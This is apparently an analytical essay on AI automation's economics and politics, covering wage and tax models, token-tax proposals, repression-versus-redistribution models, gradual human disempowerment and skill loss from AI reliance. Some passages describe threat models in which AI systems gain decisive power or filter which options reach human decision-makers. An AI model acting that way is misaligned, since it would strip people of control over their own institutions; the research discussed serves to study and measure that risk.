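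The clearest evidence for the trap would be falling profits alongside mass layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that job losses are not yet large enough for this to show. Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, argues that more than three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, labour's share of American income had not declined when measured correctly.

### How fast is too fast

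The layoff model has no growth, but in a growing economy automation has two opposite effects on wages. It lowers them by taking tasks away from people. It also raises them, because as machines become more plentiful, the tasks that still need people become the bottleneck and employers pay more for them. Whether wages rise or fall depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to the growth of everything else.

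The type of task model that economists commonly use for automation gives an exact condition. Suppose output grows at a rate g, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks at a rate δ, and the number of workers is constant. Then

wage growth = (g − δ)/σ

where σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. It is below 1 if tasks mostly need each other. Labour's share of income changes at the rate of wage growth minus g, so it holds steady only if δ = (1 − σ)g.

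Growth itself has a ceiling, G, which is the rate the economy would reach if machines did everything and saving alone limited their number. If δ is below (1 − σ)G, the scarcity of human labour holds growth down to δ/(1 − σ), and workers keep a constant share of income. If δ is above it, growth approaches G and labour's share shrinks towards zero. With σ = 0.5, a ceiling of 6 per cent a year and machines that wear out at 4 per cent a year, the threshold is 3 per cent:

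| Yearly fall in the share of tasks that need people | Long-run growth of output | Labour's long-run share of income | Wage growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 2 per cent | 40 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 4 per cent | 20 per cent | 4 per cent |
| 2.9 per cent | 5.8 per cent | 2 per cent | 5.8 per cent |
| 3.1 per cent | 6 per cent | Zero | 5.8 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 6 per cent | Zero | 2 per cent |
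| 7 per cent | 6 per cent | Zero | −2 per cent, until people cost no more than machines |

As with the wealth tax, the outcome changes continuously at this threshold, so its exact location matters little. An automation tax that slowed the pace from 3.1 to 2.9 per cent would cross the threshold and raise labour's eventual share from zero to 2 per cent. Slowing the pace from 2 to 1 per cent would double the share from 20 to 40 per cent without crossing the threshold, but it would also halve growth.

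The type of tax matters more. A tax that discourages saving lowers the ceiling G and, with it, the threshold. If the ceiling dropped from 6 to 4 per cent, the threshold would drop from 3 to 2 per cent, and a pace of automation between the two would no longer be safe for workers. In this model, workers need machines to accumulate quickly because that makes their remaining tasks valuable.

Wages and labour's share can also move in opposite directions. At a pace of 5 per cent, wages grow by 2 per cent a year while labour's share vanishes. Workers in that economy would get richer while production depended on them less and less.

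### When wages collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study the same race between automation and capital accumulation. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do any task that people can. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines automate increasingly complex ones over time. If complexity has an upper limit, machines reach it in finite time and wages collapse, however much people save. If it has no limit but very complex tasks are too rare, wages still collapse eventually. Capital can keep pushing wages up only if enough very complex tasks remain.

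*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises four simulations of this model:

| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Complex tasks never run out | They rise indefinitely, roughly in step with the returns to capital |
| AGI arrives | They grow at first, then collapse before automation is complete |
| AGI arrives sooner | The collapse starts in year 3 |
| A burst of automation, then a slower pace | They collapse early, then recover and grow again |

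In the last scenario, wages collapse but recover once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again, so a transfer could cover the loss until then. In the two AGI scenarios, labour and computing power end up earning the same return, and wages do not recover.

A tax could slow automation's progress toward more complex tasks. Korinek and Suh calculate that slowing automation in an AGI scenario may bring workers significant gains, though the economy forgoes a growing fraction of its output. But a tax cannot create more complex tasks, so if complexity has an upper limit, a tax that slows automation without stopping it only postpones the collapse.

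People may also find new kinds of work. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe a race between automation and the creation of new tasks in which people have an advantage. Their models contain a balancing loop, because automation makes labour cheaper, which reduces the incentive to automate further. In the past, this race has tended to stabilise the labour market. However, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research in which David Autor and colleagues found that automation has displaced work at a rising rate over the last forty years, and that new kinds of work have sometimes appeared too slowly to compensate.

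A very simple model shows why this race need not have a tipping point. Suppose that each year firms automate a fraction a of the tasks people do, while new human tasks replace a fraction v of the tasks machines do. People's share of all tasks then settles at v/(a + v), which is half if both rates are 2 per cent a year. Raising a to 3 per cent lowers the share to 40 per cent, and a tax that cuts a to 1 per cent raises it to 67 per cent. The outcome changes in kind only if v falls to zero, which happens if machines can do each new task as soon as it appears. People's share then shrinks towards zero at any positive a, and the tax affects only how quickly it shrinks.

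Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. Labour keeps a substantial share of income in the long run as long as some essential tasks need human thought, even if AI does all the others. Once AI can do every essential task, labour's share tends to zero. None of the taxes they survey changes whether AI can do every essential task, because that depends on technology.

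In some models, the ease of substituting AI for labour, which determines which feedback loop dominates, changes during automation. *AI and Scale* (2026) projects that automation by computer vision will reach 23 per cent of American firms, with 60 per cent of employment, by 2035. Labour's share of income first falls and then recovers, because AI starts out as an easy substitute for labour and becomes a harder one. While substitution is easy, a fall in the price of AI leads firms to buy so much more of it that it takes up a larger share of their spending. Once substitution is harder, a fall in price reduces that share. In this model, a government would be wrong to conclude from the early fall in labour's share that a reinforcing loop had taken over.

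*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) finds two thresholds in the productivity of AI. Below the lower one, nobody produces AI. Between the two, AI gradually displaces the workers it can replace from making final goods as its productivity rises. Above the upper one, none of those workers make final goods. The thresholds merge into a single all-or-nothing point only if the workers whom AI can replace are also the only ones needed to build it. As in the layoff model, the sudden switch disappears under more realistic assumptions.

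The proposed policy taxes the engineers and researchers who build AI, whose wages rise faster than the economy, and pays the workers whose wages fall. It does not try to reduce displacement. The tax rate needed to keep those workers at their old level of consumption rises at first as AI improves, then falls because a smaller share of a larger income is enough. If the goal is to share the gains equally, the rate has to keep rising.

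### When AI profits could pay for a transfer

There may also be a point at which AI earns enough to support everyone. Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, calculates how productive AI would have to be on the tasks it can automate. His yardstick is a payment of $12,000 a year to every American adult, which costs about 11 per cent of GDP. The required productivity, relative to today's automation, is proportional to

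(b / (Θ(1 − c)))^σ

where b is the cost of the transfer as a share of GDP, Θ is the share of AI income that the government captures, and c is now the share of that income that goes on computing, safety and other operating costs. He sets σ at 0.66 and c at 60 per cent.

If the government captures 14.5 per cent, roughly the effective federal tax rate on American companies, AI has to become 5.6 times as productive as today's automation. If it captures a third, the figure falls to 3.2. Further increases help less, so Nayebi sees little need for full nationalisation. At the current rate of capture, a transfer of 5 per cent of GDP would require AI to be about 3.3 times as productive as today's automation. Monopoly makes the transfer easier to fund because it increases profits, though he does not recommend it for that reason.

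The figure of 5.6 cannot be right. After costs of 60 per cent, a government that captures 14.5 per cent of the remainder gets 5.8 per cent of AI income. Even if AI income made up the entire economy, that would raise only 5.8 per cent of GDP, about half the cost of the transfer. The error arises because the formula allows AI income to exceed total output. With the same costs, no level of productivity could fund the transfer unless the government captured at least 27.5 per cent of the remainder. If it captured one-third, AI income would still have to reach about 83 per cent of GDP. The correction strengthens Nayebi's main point that better AI cannot make up for a weak tax system.

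Governments would also need the money for other commitments. American federal debt is on course to rise from 101 to 175 per cent of GDP by 2056. According to the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, faster growth from AI would reduce projected debt by 39 to 49 percentage points of GDP over three decades, which would still leave it at about 126 per cent in the most favourable scenario.

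The funding threshold is the level of AI income at which the government can afford the transfer. Crossing it would not change which feedback loop dominates, because it would start no self-reinforcing process. Firms would have the same reasons to replace workers, as the basic income in the layoff model shows. Whether a state that could afford the transfer would keep paying it is a separate question.

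### Token taxes and other proposals

Politicians and company executives have begun to propose taxes on AI. Many would tax tokens, the units of text in which AI companies measure and sell the use of their models. PYMNTS describes two designs, one that charges data centre operators and one that charges businesses and consumers for the AI processing they use.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI companies pay 3 per cent of their revenue from model use, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. The newsletter also describes a proposal for a rate close to that of employers' payroll taxes. Representative Greg Casar has introduced a bill that would tax large AI companies on the value of their tokens or on their AI revenue, whichever is higher. His office says the money would fund jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure and care. Senator Brian Schatz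 has drafted a tax on AI revenue to pay for retraining, as Stocktwits' *AI Tax Coming?* reports. Senator Bernie Sanders has a plan to take half the shares of certain AI companies and pay Americans a yearly dividend, according to Leddy in Checkpoint News. Senator Mark Kelly wants AI companies to contribute to a fund for workers, but Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* notes that he has not specified an amount.

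| Proposal | What it taxes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Revenue from model use | 3 per cent |
| Casar | Token value or AI revenue, whichever is higher | Rises with unemployment |
| Schatz | AI companies' revenue | Progressive |
| Sanders | Shares of certain AI companies | 50 per cent, once |
| Kelly | Contribution from AI companies | Not specified |

The named rates are small compared with the taxes needed in the layoff model. With AI at 0.8 of the wage, a 3 per cent levy that providers passed on in full would add 0.024 to the cost of a task, while the switch in the all-or-nothing example requires 0.165, or 21 per cent of the AI price. With AI at 0.3, the levy would add only 0.009, and the corrective tax of 0.315 would exceed the price of the AI itself. These figures depend on assumed parameters, but in general a tax set as a percentage of the AI price adds less to the cost of a task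 as AI gets cheaper, while the spending lost with each layoff depends on the wage. Sanders's plan would not affect the decision to automate in this model, because it changes who owns the profits but not the saving per task.

The tax base matters as much as the rate. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for research on a token tax, using 10 per cent as an illustrative rate. They see the tax partly as a defence against gradual disempowerment, but they would tax only final consumers and exempt sales between businesses, to avoid discouraging investment. The tax could raise revenue wherever people use AI, including in countries that host no AI companies. Because of the exemption, though, it would have little effect on a firm's decision about whether to replace its staff.

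Casar does want to change that decision, and has argued for a higher rate on AI that big corporations use. But the number of tokens a company buys is a poor measure of its layoffs, because a company whose employees use AI to do better work may buy as many as one that has dismissed its employees. The tax in the layoff model falls only on tasks that people no longer do.

Growiec and colleagues expect revenue from token taxes to become insignificant relative to the economy over time. In their framework, AI software becomes abundant and the hardware it runs on, such as computer chips and robots, is the scarce factor, so the software's share of income tends to zero. They favour taxing capital or giving everyone a stake in it. This is compatible with the layoff model, in which a tax on capital income achieves nothing, because that result is about whether the tax slows automation, while Growiec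 and colleagues are concerned with whether it spreads the proceeds.

Under Casar's bill, the tax rate would rise automatically with unemployment. This would make the rate part of a balancing loop instead of a fixed parameter. Layoffs would raise unemployment, unemployment would raise the tax, and the tax would discourage further layoffs and pay for new jobs. Congress would not have to know where any threshold was, because the rate would keep rising until unemployment stopped rising. The loop's strength would depend on how steeply the rate climbed and how fast firms responded.

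Such a loop works only if the harm shows up as unemployment. In Jackson and Kanik's model it never would, because displaced workers all find other work at lower pay. Another of Schatz's draft bills has a similar trigger, which would start a government-wide response if unemployment stayed above 5.5 per cent for two consecutive quarters. The government would know exactly where this threshold is, having chosen it, but workers could lose a good deal of income and bargaining power without unemployment ever crossing it.

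## Whether redistribution lasts when workers lose bargaining power

The calculations so far assume that a government sets a tax rate and keeps it. In a democracy, keeping it depends mostly on support from people who live on wages, acting through votes, unions and parties. If AI makes their work less valuable and weakens their political influence, the tax rate is no longer a fixed parameter but part of the feedback loop it is meant to counteract. Large fortunes can erode a wealth tax by buying influence, but the danger here is that the people who receive the transfers lose their influence, which might leave a government able to afford the transfers but with little reason to pay them.

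### How losses in one area could spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments look after citizens partly because they need them. Citizens pay most of the taxes, staff the army, police and civil service, and obey most laws without coercion. AI could take over many of these roles. A government funded by taxes on AI companies loses less revenue when its people are badly educated, and an automated police force has fewer officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

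Redistribution could add to the problem by making households more dependent on the state. Suppose a household gets four-fifths of its income from wages and a fifth from the state. If AI reverses these shares, the household may be no poorer, but the government could now threaten to cut off four-fifths of its income instead of a fifth. The same transfer can therefore strengthen a balancing loop in the economy and a reinforcing loop in politics. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people's economic security comes to depend on a state that is under similar pressures.

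Most of the links in their account rest on precedent or analogy:

| Link | Support that Kulveit and colleagues offer |
|---|---|
| States that need citizens less give them less say | Analogy with oil-funded states, and the history of states that extended rights when they needed taxpayers and soldiers |
| Automated security forces make protest less effective | Reasoning from present surveillance technology |
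| Companies that profit from replacing people influence law and opinion | Precedent of the tobacco industry |
| People who depend on transfers lose influence over the state | Reasoning from the historical link between taxation and representation |
| Culture made by AI stops serving people | Analogy with biological evolution |

The precedents make each link plausible, but they don't give its strength.

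### The comparison with oil states

The first link in the table draws on "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their people. According to Kulveit and colleagues, citizens who pay no tax participate less in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

This pattern gives more reason to worry about losing political influence than about losing income. Several Gulf monarchies have provided generous services and public jobs to their citizens for decades while giving them little say in government. An AI-funded state that followed their example might keep paying transfers long after elections had stopped mattering.

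The effect of oil is also hard to isolate. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, whereas most Gulf monarchies had few democratic institutions to lose. If that difference matters, a country's institutions when new revenue arrives may be more important than the revenue.

AI income may also make a government more dependent on its people than oil income does. Oil states sell much of their oil abroad, while AI companies sell partly to domestic households and the firms that serve them, so AI revenue depends on people having money to spend. This dependence weakens if AI companies mostly sell to each other. Oil states also still need human soldiers, police and officials, so if AI replaced those too, the comparison with oil states would understate the danger to redistribution.

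### A model of automation and revolt

*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models the political side mathematically. In the model, society consists of capital owners, who live on profits, and workers, who live on wages. Machines and people can both do any task, and someone has to decide what share to automate.

The two groups want very different shares. If there is as much capital as labour, and one task can only partly make up for another (an elasticity of 0.8), the equations give these outcomes:

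| Who chooses the level of automation | Tasks automated | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 24 per cent | 1.69 | 1.36 |
| Competing firms | 50 per cent | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Capital owners as a group, with no risk of revolt | 76 per cent | 1.69 | 0.33 |

Competing firms automate to the point that maximises total output. Owners acting as a group would automate further, because giving more tasks to machines raises the return on capital even as total output falls.

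Workers can revolt, and if they succeed they take all the capital. Each has only a rough idea of how strong the regime is, and a revolt succeeds only if enough of them join. A worker who joins gives up the wage. In the equilibrium of this game,

chance that the owners stay in power = (labour's share of income / capital's share of income) / β

where β measures the strength of the threat, meaning how much workers value a successful revolt relative to capital income. If β is 3 and labour gets 60 per cent of income, the owners have a 50 per cent chance of staying in power in each period. If automation cuts labour's share to 50 per cent, the chance drops to 33 per cent. Firms ignore this risk, since no single firm's automation changes it noticeably.

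Acemoglu and colleagues then add a state that acts for the owners as a group. If limiting automation is its only tool, it chooses the same level that workers would choose, 24 per cent in the table. More automation would raise the owners' income, but the added risk of losing everything would outweigh the gain. Workers do well in this case because their rulers fear them and have no other way to protect themselves.

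### Redistribution or repression

The state can also tax everyone's income and spend the money on public services, which workers lose if they join a revolt. Or it can pay for repression, which costs a fixed share of output, R, and leaves a small risk of revolt, χ.

Redistribution gets more expensive as capital accumulates. More capital leads to more automation, which shrinks labour's share, so services have to keep workers loyal when wages no longer do. If workers value each dollar of services at four dollars, the best tax for the owners rises from a third of output when capital is scarce to half when it is abundant. The risk of revolt rises too. Repression costs the same share of output at every level of capital, so it becomes more attractive as the owners' share of income grows.

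In one of the paper's illustrations, repression costs 65 per cent of output, χ is 5 per cent and β is 3.25. With these values, the state switches from redistribution to repression when there are about 15 units of capital per worker, where one unit can do one worker's job. At that point:

| Per worker | Redistribution | Repression |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 15.6 | 14.9 |
| Risk of a successful revolt in each period | 33 per cent | 5 per cent |
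| Owners' income if they stay in power | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| Owners' expected income | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Wage after tax | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Public services | 7.6 | None |

The owners are indifferent between the two policies, so slightly more capital is enough to tip the decision to repression, and workers then lose almost everything. The switch has no hysteresis, because the state would return to redistribution if repression became more expensive or capital shrank. Repression lasts in the model only because capital keeps growing.

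### What keeps redistribution going

When capital is very abundant, owners who redistribute keep half of output if no revolt succeeds, while owners who repress keep a share 1 − R with probability 1 − χ. Redistribution therefore lasts only if it gives owners at least a 2(1 − χ)(1 − R) chance of staying in power. With χ at 5 per cent, this is possible only if repression costs more than about 47 per cent of output, far more than peacetime armies and police forces cost. Repression may also reduce output by driving away or demoralising skilled people, but this loss matters less once machines do most of the work.

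Acemoglu and colleagues leave out threats so weak that redistribution could completely remove the risk of revolt. Extending their formulas to these cases shows that the owners would pay just enough to prevent a revolt, provided this cost them less than repression. If R is 10 per cent and χ is 5 per cent, that limit is 14.5 per cent of output. Workers who pose a weak threat may therefore receive a lasting transfer, but it shrinks towards zero as the threat weakens.

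The same limit appears when the paper starts from a democracy. Workers vote for the highest tax the government can collect, and the owners can pay for a coup that installs a repressive regime. In the long run they do so if the tax exceeds 1 − (1 − χ)(1 − R):

| Cost of repression, as a share of output | Highest risk of revolt at which an owners' state still redistributes | Highest democratic tax that owners tolerate |
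|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | Represses at any risk | 14.5 per cent |
| 30 per cent | Represses at any risk | 33.5 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 5 per cent | 52.5 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 62 per cent | 81 per cent |

(The table assumes that χ is 5 per cent and, in the middle column, that the threat is strong enough for some risk of revolt to remain.)

The limit on the democratic tax falls as capital accumulates. With R at 30 per cent, the owners tolerate a tax of about 39 per cent when there is as much capital as labour, but only 34 per cent when there is ten times as much. A constant tax of 36 per cent would therefore be safe at first but provoke a coup later.

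AI could lower the limit further. Acemoglu and colleagues note that it may make repression cheaper, and Kulveit and colleagues expect it to replace people who might disobey orders. In the model, firms create fewer new kinds of human work than would be best for the owners. A state acting for the owners corrects this, but the threshold between redistribution and repression stays the same.

The model's main weakness is that it treats owners as a single group with a single aim. It also leaves out lobbying and an army with its own interests. In the historical cases that Acemoglu and colleagues cite, the Mexican state repressed miners who feared displacement, while American authorities found new ways to compensate coal miners after strikes in 1902 and 1943. Brazil answered land protests in the 1990s with both repression and redistribution, a combination that the model rules out. The paper calls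 for systematic evidence on how automation affects politics.

### Two stable levels of redistribution

Redistribution can also collapse without a coup if voters stop supporting it. In *Unequal Societies*, Bénabou (2000) asks why countries as similar as the United States and those of Western Europe redistribute such different amounts. In his model, poor families often can't borrow to pay for education or insure themselves against bad luck, so some redistribution makes the whole society better off. It has wide support when incomes are fairly equal, but support falls when they are very unequal, because more people with influence stand to lose from it. Less redistribution then keeps poor families from catching up, so inequality persists.

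These effects form a reinforcing loop with two stable states. As an invented example, suppose voters support high transfers when the Gini coefficient is below 0.40 and low transfers when it is above. Over each generation, high transfers move the Gini halfway to 0.30 and low transfers move it halfway to 0.50. If a burst of automation raises the Gini from 0.30 to 0.38, it falls back to 0.34 in the next generation. If the burst raises it to 0.42, voters cut transfers, and the Gini climbs to 0.46, then 0.48, and approaches 0.50. This is a tipping point in the strict sense because the loop sustains the change after the burst ends. In the earlier version of the theory (Bénabou 1996), temporary political shocks can also have permanent effects.

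Differences between rich countries are consistent with this. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) compares the United States, Britain and Finland in 2019, when their Ginis before taxes and transfers were almost identical, at 0.505 to 0.512. After taxes and transfers, they were 0.395, 0.366 and 0.273 respectively. But this comparison can't show that each country is in its own stable state, since lasting differences in history or culture could produce the same figures.

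Technology developed elsewhere may also push a country out of its high-redistribution state. In later work, Bénabou shows how the spread of technology can "export" inequality across borders and make it harder for countries to keep different social institutions.

Voters can try to control automation itself, as well as taxes. *Towards a Political Economy of Automation* (Jacobs and Zamparelli, 2025) compares one-person-one-vote and one-dollar-one-vote systems. If wealth is more concentrated than labour income, the first automates less than competing firms would, while the second may automate too much. Switching between them is much like moving between the first and last rows of the earlier table on automation. The more concentrated wealth is, the more the two systems differ in how much they automate. If political power in a country shifted from votes towards money, automation could therefore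 rise sharply without any advance in technology. Jacobs and Zamparelli calculate that the choice of system could substantially change labour's share of income in the United States.

### Owning AI instead of taxing it

The researcher Tom Davidson thinks that people can keep their economic power without wages. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that humans own the capital, so by default they receive the income from AI, and AI systems can invest it for them. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems. If wages stayed higher, governments could tax them at more than 50 per cent.

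Davidson accepts that this could leave most people powerless, because few people own much capital. He disputes that everyone would lose control, including company heads and political leaders. If AI systems reliably do what people intend, he guesses that such a universal loss of control is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He and Kulveit and colleagues therefore disagree less than they first appear to about whether workers could still secure redistribution.

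In the comments, Jan Kulveit argued that both ownership and taxation would depend more on the state, which has to enforce property rights and collect the tax. Davidson asked why they would depend on it more than they do now. A co-author answered that people who lose their savings today can still work, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Kulveit also doubted that formal ownership guarantees control, since Britain still collects taxes in the king's name but the king has almost no say in how the government uses them. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose this power quietly, since one was executed and another deposed.

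Davidson also suggests a way to make people less dependent on the state. The government could use AI taxes to give everyone a one-time sum, require them by law to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. Unlike a yearly transfer, this would not need continued funding from later governments. Citizens would also have property to defend, although a government could still confiscate it.

The spending rule would protect people's income better than their influence. Suppose the funds start with a fifth of all wealth, earn 5 per cent a year and pay out all their earnings. If total wealth also grows by 5 per cent a year, the funds will hold less than 5 per cent of it after 30 years. To keep their share, citizens would have to reinvest all the earnings, as the richest owners can afford to do.

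### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only reinforcing loops. In his view, they describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, which is rare in history. People organise against changes they dislike, and may do so before those changes happen. This point about timing is strong because workers who act on a forecast still have jobs and can strike.

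The criticism is less convincing as a description of the original paper, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, boycotts and protest, and argue that AI would weaken them. The disagreement is about how strong these balancing loops are and how long they last, which neither paper measures. Jedlička doesn't promise a good outcome either, because he expects conflict to make the future less predictable. In the repression model, a stronger threat of revolt can bring repression sooner.

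Some evidence suggests that automation weakens organised labour. *Unions and robots* studied American congressional districts from 2004 to 2014 and found that members of Congress became less likely to vote with unions as firms in their districts adopted more robots. The suggested reason is that robots made skilled workers more productive, so they gave up more by spending time on union activity, and membership fell. If so, workers lost influence without first becoming poorer. The data cover industrial robots, and AI that replaces skilled workers could have a different effect.

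A slow decline may also provoke less resistance than a sudden one. In Ova's model, people revolt only when their living standards fall well below what they are used to, and they gradually get used to less. The chance for a revolution ends after roughly four to nine years. If people get halfway used to a new standard of living in two years, a sudden fall of 20 per cent initially leaves them 20 per cent below what they expect, but the same fall spread over ten years never leaves them more than about 6 per cent below it. Ova adds that personalised news feeds make revolt harder to coordinate, because people who share a grievance can't see how many others have it. This is a theory with estimated parameters, not a test, and it conflicts with the repression model, in which the risk of revolt depends on how unequal incomes are, not how fast they changed. If Ova is right, gradual disempowerment would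 meet little of the opposition that Jedlička expects.

### Measuring who can still decide

A government would have to measure people's influence separately from their income to know whether they could still defend a transfer. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to do this in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for the research organisation RAND. They use decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a decision if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would take away that power. Their three measures are how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to the minimal ones.

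On a panel of five that decides by majority, any three members can make a decision. If AI systems hold two seats, the three humans can still decide anything by agreeing. If AI systems hold three, they can decide without any human, and the two remaining humans need at least one AI system's vote to decide anything. The third seat therefore matters far more than the first two, although each changes the panel's make-up by the same amount.

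Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people can lose influence: fewer humans take part in decisions, AI systems gain decision-making power, or AI systems control which options reach the humans. Counting the seats humans hold would not reveal the third. A panel of five humans has little real power if an AI system writes the only two proposals they see.

The process ends when a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could consist of AI systems or a few human owners, so the model covers both Davidson's worry and that of Kulveit and colleagues. The model defines this end state precisely, but does not show how far a real country is from it or at what point the loss becomes irreversible. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government and the military, and regular checks on whether organisations could hand decisions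 back to people.

### Acting early and acting strongly

The repression model and Bénabou's theory have different implications for the timing of redistribution. In the repression model, the past matters only through the amount of capital. A high tax today can help protect a high tax in 30 years only if it slows accumulation or changes the cost of repression. A higher tax can even do harm, because the coup comes sooner the further the tax exceeds what owners will tolerate.

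| Change | Effect in the repression model |
|---|---|
| Make repression costlier or less reliable | Raises the tax that owners tolerate |
| Provide services that workers value more | Favours redistribution |
| Weaken the threat of revolt | Favours redistribution, but may shrink it |
| Slow the growth of capital | Postpones the switch to repression |
| Create new human tasks | None |
| Raise a democratic tax | Makes a coup more likely |

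In Bénabou's theory, by contrast, a government that acts early can succeed with a smaller intervention. In the invented example, a government that acts when the Gini is 0.42 has to lower it by just over 0.02 to restore support for high transfers. If the government waits one generation, the required reduction is more than 0.06, and after two generations it is more than 0.08. A government that acts late could still succeed with a large enough one-off transfer of wealth, but it would have to pass the transfer when support for redistribution was already weak.

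Both accounts favour acting early on the institutions that protect a transfer, even where they disagree about the transfer itself. A law that kept humans in the police and the army would make repression less reliable and so raise the tax that owners tolerate. Soldiers and police officers are best placed to insist on such a law while the state still needs them.

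## Loss of human skill through reliance on AI

A law that keeps people in a job protects their influence only while they can still do the job. Skill is a stock that grows with practice and shrinks with disuse. An accountant who researches tax questions herself learns the rules, and the more rules she knows, the more she learns from the next question. If she hands the research to an AI system, she forgets some of the rules. The next question would then take her longer to answer alone, which makes delegating it more attractive. Both loops are reinforcing, but balancing loops limit them because an expert has less left to learn and more to forget.

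### A threshold in AI use

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models the ability to diagnose unfamiliar problems and find new ways of working. Let z be this skill and a the intensity of AI use, both from 0 to 1, and let s be the amount of exploring that people still do for themselves. Then

s = s₀ − αa

dz/dt = η s z^γ (1 − z) − ρ(1 − s) z

Here s₀ is the amount of exploring without AI, α is how strongly AI displaces exploring, η is how fast exploring builds skill, and ρ is how fast skill decays without exploring. The exponent γ sets how much learning depends on existing skill. Battu's illustration uses η = 4, ρ = 1, γ = 2, s₀ = 0.85 and α = 0.60.

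With γ = 2, this is the equation for cycling that spreads through groups, with ηs as the strength of persuasion and ρ(1 − s) as the rate of giving up. AI use weakens the first and raises the second, and the two reach a fold at a = 0.583:

| AI intensity | Skill settles at | Skill needed to avoid collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
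| 0.59 | Zero | No level is enough |

The collapse is slow just past the threshold. At 0.59, skill takes about 40 time units to fall from 0.54 to 0.05. One unit is the time a completely unused skill takes to shrink by about two-thirds, but Battu does not say how long a unit is in years. The loss may go unnoticed, because people can keep performing well on familiar tasks until the work changes.

Cutting AI use restores skill only if skill is still above the unstable state in the right-hand column. If skill has fallen to 0.20, reducing AI intensity from 0.59 to 0.50 is not enough, because recovery at that intensity requires skill above 0.29. Intensity has to fall below 0.40. If people stop using AI altogether, skill recovers from any level above 0.05. With these values, hysteresis is a serious obstacle for people who only cut back but a minor one for people who can stop using AI.

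### The assumption behind the threshold

The fold exists only because Battu sets γ above 1. This means increasing returns: someone with half the skill gains less than half as much from an hour of exploring, leaving aside how much each still has to learn. Keeping the other values and changing γ gives:

| γ | Critical AI intensity | Skill at 0.58 | Skill at 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.752 | 0.746 |
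| 1.5 | 0.76 | 0.705 | 0.695 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.545 | Zero |
| 3 | 0.37 | Zero | Zero |

At γ = 1, even maximum AI use leaves skill at 0.25, and it grows back when AI use falls.

Battu justifies increasing returns by pointing out that rebuilding a weak skill often takes mentors, established routines and institutional memory. This is plausible for a hospital department or engineering firm that has lost its last experienced staff, but less so for one person who is out of practice, since people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Battu does not estimate γ from data, and calls the figures illustrations of the mechanism.

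### The enrichment paradox

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, include the decision to delegate, which Battu leaves outside the model. Their title borrows from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey. In their model, better AI destabilises human skill. With the symbols renamed, the equations are

dH/dt = L(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − F H D

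dD/dt = [G(K − H) + C D] D(1 − D)

H is human skill, D is the share of tasks that people delegate, and K is the capability of AI, where 1 is full human competence. L and F are the rates of learning and forgetting, and ε is a small term that allows learning from nothing. People delegate more when AI is better than they are (G) and when others delegate (C).

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with some randomness in their behaviour. Average skill stayed above 0.80 for K below 0.80, but was 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. They place the threshold near 0.85, where the decline is steepest, and report that it ranges from about 0.82 to 0.92 under other parameter values.

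In the equations, the threshold is K = 1, and below it a population with full skill and no delegation stays as it is. Park and colleagues attribute the gap between this threshold and their figure of 0.85 to noise-induced tipping, but the gap also depends on where the population starts. Their simulated people begin with an average skill of 0.8 and delegate 10 per cent of their tasks. At K = 0.85, the equations with the paper's baseline rates give a balance point of 0.94 for skill and 9 per cent for delegation. The simulated population starts with less skill and more delegation than this, so it would decline even without noise. According to the paper's supplement, a population that starts with a skill of 0.95 and delegates 2 per cent of its tasks keeps nearly all its skill at every K below 1.

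The equations also don't support the claim that the loss is practically irreversible. Park and colleagues say that a population with no skill would need about 2,000 time steps without AI to get back to 0.5. Their figure assumes that learning stays at its very slow initial rate, but learning speeds up as skill returns. Solving their equation gives about 92 steps. Losing the skill takes about as long, since full delegation at the baseline forgetting rate lowers it from 0.8 to 0.05 in 92 steps. In this model, dependence lasts mainly because people keep delegating while AI is available, and difficulty relearning contributes much less.

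### How well the data support it

Park and colleagues calibrated the forgetting rate with four earlier studies:

| Skill | Reported loss | Exposure | Forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, with GPT-4 | 17 per cent | 4 sessions | 0.047 a session |
| Finding growths in colonoscopies, with AI | 21 per cent | 12 weeks | 0.020 a week |
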